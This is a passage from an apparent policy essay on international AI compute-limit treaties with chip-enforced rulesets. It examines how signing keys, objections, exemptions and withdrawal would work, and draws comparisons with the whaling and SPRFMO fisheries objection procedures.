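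Every party, including the states that had objected, would have to trust the holder of this key. The body might miscount the objections, sign under pressure from its host government or lose the key to thieves. It might also refuse to sign a change the parties had validly accepted. Secretariats can make mistakes under existing treaties, but governments normally have time to correct a faulty notice before anyone acts on it. Chips could start applying a wrongly signed ruleset within hours.

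The parties could reduce the trust needed by splitting the key among, say, seven officials from different regions and requiring five of them to sign. They could also restrict what the key can change. A chip can't check whether a ruleset is unfair, but it can check whether a number falls within fixed bounds. The treaty body's signature could be valid only for moving the compute limit within a set range, such as 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while any other change to the firmware would need every approver's signature. Corrupt officials could then set a bad limit within that range but could not add a duty to report private data. If the body failed to sign within 30 days, a large majority of the parties could sign instead.

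### Ten parties and one objector

Suppose ten states have a treaty modelled on SOLAS, under which an amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, in this case at least four. They adopt an amendment that lowers the compute limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. One government objects and the other nine say nothing. Legally, the new limit binds those nine, while the objector keeps the old one.

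The effect on their chips depends on whose signatures those chips require. The table covers the case where the parties extend the old ruleset whenever a new one fails, so that no chip locks down.

| Signatures required | Limit on the nine silent states' chips | Limit on the objector's chips |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Any seven states | 10²⁴ if at least seven of the nine sign, otherwise 10²⁵ | Same as the others |
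| The treaty body | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| The treaty body, which also signs a separate ruleset for the objector | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

Only the last arrangement reproduces the legal result. If all ten must sign, the objector has a veto the treaty never gave it. The other nine would then have to enforce the lower limit through inspectors and national laws, because the chips would still allow training runs up to the old limit.

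Requiring seven signatures looks like a better match. When *k* of *n* states must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a ruleset by withholding their signatures. Here that is four, the same number as in the treaty. But a missing signature has the same effect on the chips whether a government objected or just didn't get round to signing. If one government refuses and three others are slow to sign, the change fails even though only one state opposed it.

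The problem grows with the number of parties. SOLAS has 167 parties, and any 56 of them can block an amendment. To give 56 parties the same power over chips, the treaty would have to require 112 signatures, which is also the number of acceptances the abandoned 1960 procedure would need today.

A signing key held by the treaty body avoids this problem. Besides counting objections, the body could apply a second test, such as the objectors' share of the world's computing power. But if it signs only one ruleset, the tenth state's objection has no effect on the chips in that state. Every data centre there applies the new limit, even though the limit does not legally bind the country.

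### What each right needs from the hardware

Aarne and Petrie, and Petrie and colleagues, describe most of the hardware functions in the next table. The verdicts and the pairing of functions with treaty rights are inferences from their designs. "Formal only" means that a state keeps the legal right but its chips still apply the rule.

| Treaty right | What the chips must support | Result |
|---|---|---|
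| Collective block | Signatures that objectors can withhold, or a treaty body's key that stays unused if enough states object | Survives |
| Individual objection | A separate ruleset for the objector's chips, with reliable location or ownership data | Survives only by design |
| Temporary exemption | A longer update lifetime for one state's chips, and an accurate clock | Survives only by design |
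| Notified difference | A national ruleset, and a report of the version in use | Survives only by design |
| Withdrawal | A way to release the departing state's chips | Formal only for most states |

Individual objection is the most demanding opt-out, since the objector's chips must accept a ruleset that every other chip rejects. Petrie and colleagues expect a ruleset to be the same for everyone in most cases, which makes it hard for those who write it to single out one actor. Allowing individual objections would weaken this protection against abuse, because a system that can exempt one state's chips can also single them out for restrictions.

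The chips would also need to establish which state they were in. They could do this by timing a signal to and from a trusted server, called a landmark. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the landmark. An owner can delay the signal to make a chip seem further away, but not closer, so it is hard to disguise a chip abroad as one inside the objecting state.

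According to Petrie and colleagues, this method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but whoever controls the landmarks can decide what counts as an allowed location. An objector that ran its own landmarks could secretly move one abroad and exempt the chips around it, so the other parties would probably insist on supervising the landmarks.

A chip's location does not show who is using it, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG devices cannot verify who really benefits from a computation. A company from one of the nine states could rent chips in the objecting state and train a model there with 10²⁵ FLOP. A registry of owners would leave the same gap, because cloud customers do not own the chips they use. The nine governments would need laws forbidding their companies to use the exemption.

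Someone also has to sign the objector's ruleset. If the objector signed alone, it could raise its own limit to 10²⁶. Petrie and colleagues see a similar danger in letting individual states permanently approve workloads for themselves, which could undermine international rulesets. If the treaty body signed, the objector would need that body's cooperation every three months. A reasonable compromise would let the objector extend the old ruleset on its registered chips but not change it.

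A temporary exemption could use the same extension with an end date. Accurate timekeeping is one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals, so the exemption would end without a further decision. This would improve on SOLAS, which relies on the exempted government to start applying the amendment when its year is over. But a one-year exemption from a compute limit would give a state with 10,000 H100s enough time to complete a dozen training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

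Notified differences work best with chips that report their activity rather than block it. ICAO has trouble finding out which differences its members have failed to file. A chip could report which version of the ruleset it runs, and other governments could compare that with the state's notice. But some chips might never report, because a government could claim to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the government could rebuild confidence by verifiably denying those chips the licences they need to operate.

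If chips accept only the common ruleset, however, a state has no difference to notify. The binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe would give states more room to opt out. Each state would lock its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to the others that it had done so. States could also promise to renew each lock some time before it expired, so a missed renewal would warn the others that a state might be about to leave. Making one state's lock depend automatically on another's is difficult, so the states might take turns, locking some of their chips each time.

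### The baseline ruleset as a partial exit

A state that rejects a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline, but what that allows depends on how the parties define it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a cluster could run anything if it was small enough to be harmless and its chips could confirm that its outside connections were too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. Larger clusters could run only permanently approved workloads.

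Falling back on the baseline would let an objector avoid some changes. If a majority added an intrusive reporting duty, the objector could escape it and its hospitals could keep using approved models. If the majority instead removed a model from the permitted list, the baseline would help only if the model's earlier approval had been permanent.

The baseline does not help a state that rejects a lower compute limit. Suppose the baseline allowed any computation on up to 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the tenth state in the example could do less under the baseline than under the limit it had rejected. The baseline also creates a lasting risk for everyone else. Petrie and colleagues note that it would be hard to force owners to update the baseline, so nobody could reliably close a loophole discovered later.

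### The effect of one exempt state

Even if the chips applied each state's objection correctly, the exempt state could train models that the other nine had given up. The danger depends partly on how many chips it has, since a state with 1,000 H100s would need most of a year for one run at the old limit. A small exempt state could attract foreign investors and expand quickly, but the treaty could prevent this by limiting the exemption to chips that were on the registry when the state objected.

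Rivals would find the arrangement hard to tolerate. An open exemption is less alarming than a secret escape from the ruleset because other governments can see it and prepare, but it creates a similar imbalance. It seems sensible to deny an exempt state any vote on the limit for the others. Otherwise it could keep 10²⁵ for itself and vote to hold its rivals at 10²⁴. The other nine would also want to be able to return quickly to the old limit.

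The treaty could grant the exemption on condition that any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP stays on the objector's registered chips, with agreed safeguards switched on. A guarantee processor can encrypt a finished model so that only specified devices can run it. These conditions would make the model harder to steal or export, but would not stop the exempt government from using it or prevent an accident during training.

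The case for exemptions depends on what the objector would do without one. An exempt state still has a limit of 10²⁵ and must accept inspections, while a state outside the treaty has no limit. The other members are therefore better off exempting a state that would otherwise refuse to join, or would leave after losing an important vote. If the state would have stayed and complied, exempting it weakens the limit with no benefit to them. Governments have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave, so negotiators may not know which case they face.

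### How fisheries treaties handle objections

Under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946), three quarters of the members voting can change the catch rules. A change takes effect for every member after 90 days unless a government objects. A single objection postpones it for everyone by at least another 90 days, during which other governments may object too. Governments can therefore reconsider once they know that a competitor has objected and will be exempt, which would also be useful in an AI treaty.

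In 1982, the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru later withdrew its objection. Japan also withdrew, under threat of losing access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member. Japan went on catching whales under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify for such permits, and in 2019 Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling.

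The right to object may thus have kept Norway in the treaty, while Japan gave up its objection, then used another exception and eventually left. Two countries are not much evidence, and Japan had other grievances. The moratorium could still work despite Norway's objection, since every country that stopped whaling reduced the number of whales killed. A single training run, by contrast, could defeat a compute limit.

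A newer fisheries treaty makes objections harder to abuse. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) manages jack mackerel and other species, mainly on the high seas. Its members decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by a three-quarters vote. A member then has 60 days to object. It must argue that the decision either unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the relevant law of the sea. It must also adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect and starts on the same date. A review panel forms within 30 days of the end of the objection period and has 45 days to assess the grounds and the alternative.

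Russia was the first to use the procedure. *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (SPRFMO Review Panel, 2013) explains that the members had limited the 2013 catch of jack mackerel to 360,000 tonnes and divided it according to their catches in 2010. They gave Russia nothing because they doubted its reported catch of 41,315 tonnes. Russia attributed all of it to one ship, the *Lafayette*, but French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peruvian records showed that four other vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it. Russia objected and set itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes, the share it would have received if the members had accepted its reported catch.

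The panel agreed with Russia that the decision was discriminatory, finding no convincing reason to deny any share of the catch to a country with a long history in the fishery. But it also found that Russia's own limit was not equivalent to the original decision, because the extra catch could leave less for other members. It recommended that Russia fish only if the total catch seemed likely to stay below 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure. Russia accepted the recommendations, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013).

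Ten years later, Russia objected again after losing a vote by 13 to 3. The members had cut its share of the catch from 3.28 to 3.02 per cent, and Russia argued that they needed its consent to do so. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) finds no basis in the convention for this argument. But it also finds that the process discriminated against Russia, because the members had spent only five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years and had paid too little attention to ideas and proposals of interest to Russia and members in a similar position. The panel allowed Russia 33,974 tonnes, somewhat more than the members had given it, but the limit on the total catch remained binding.

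In both cases, Russia got a remedy for unfair treatment without an exemption from the overall limit. An AI treaty could restrict objections in the same way. A state could not reject a compute limit merely because it was costly, but it could challenge a ruleset that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that country. Aarne and Petrie worry about this kind of abuse. The panel could instruct the treaty body to sign a corrected ruleset, so a successful objector would not depend on the majority's goodwill.

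Equivalent measures would be much harder to define for AI. Russia could take fish that others had left because a catch limit is a shared total, but a limit on each training run leaves no unused portion to share out. An objector might offer stricter safety tests in return for a higher limit. The panel would then have to judge whether a well-tested model at 10²⁵ FLOP was as safe as an ordinary one at 10²⁴, which it could not do with existing tests.

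The procedure is also slow for AI. A panel can report as late as 135 days after members receive notice of a decision, long enough for four training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. In 2013, about six months passed between the original decision and Russia's acceptance, more than half of the year that the catch limit covered.

An AI treaty should therefore apply a reduced limit provisionally while a panel considers an objection. A state that won its case would lose only a few months of training. The South Pacific convention offers a partial precedent. Its members cannot use the objection procedure against temporary emergency measures, but they can challenge them through dispute settlement.

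Russia's cooperation in 2013 shows only that a major power will accept such a panel when the stakes are low. The dispute concerned at most 19,944 tonnes of fish. A government that thought its security was at risk might ignore a panel's findings, though that would be harder if its chips enforced them.

### Leaving the treaty while the chips stay locked

Withdrawal creates the largest difference between what the law requires and what the chips enforce. If the tenth state gives notice and leaves the treaty a year later, its legal duty to respect the limit ends, but its chips still contain the manufacturer's public keys and reject any ruleset without the required signatures. The former member can keep installing rulesets over which it no longer has a say, or it can let its chips expire. A court might order the remaining parties to release the chips, but it could not release them itself without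 a signing key.

Aarne and Petrie regard the lack of a sudden exit as an advantage. A state could still leave gradually by making its own unrestricted chips, but in 2025 no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately keep production divided, which would make withdrawal slow for all of them.

A slow exit seems justified for a compute limit, but a state that can never free its chips has lost the right to leave, which may have persuaded its legislature to join. The parties could agree in advance on a departure ruleset that returns the departing state's chips, after the notice period, to the last limit the state accepted. The chips could time the notice period with their own clocks, but they could not confirm that the other parties had received the notice. A state might show a signed notice only to its own chips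 and wait out the year in secret. An outside body would therefore have to countersign the notice, and it might refuse. A wrongful refusal would be less likely to block the exit if any one of several independent bodies could countersign.

Chips that only report violations would avoid this problem, because a state that left the agreement could change what it ran the same day. But Aarne and Petrie warn that if such an agreement collapsed, its members could immediately redirect large amounts of unrestricted computing power to previously forbidden training.

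If chips enforce the rules, the right to leave would be more useful to some states than to others. A state with its own chip factories or a large stock of older, unrestricted chips could make some use of its legal freedom. A state that imported all its chips might still need signatures from the remaining members after it left, so it has the strongest reason to demand a departure ruleset before it joins.
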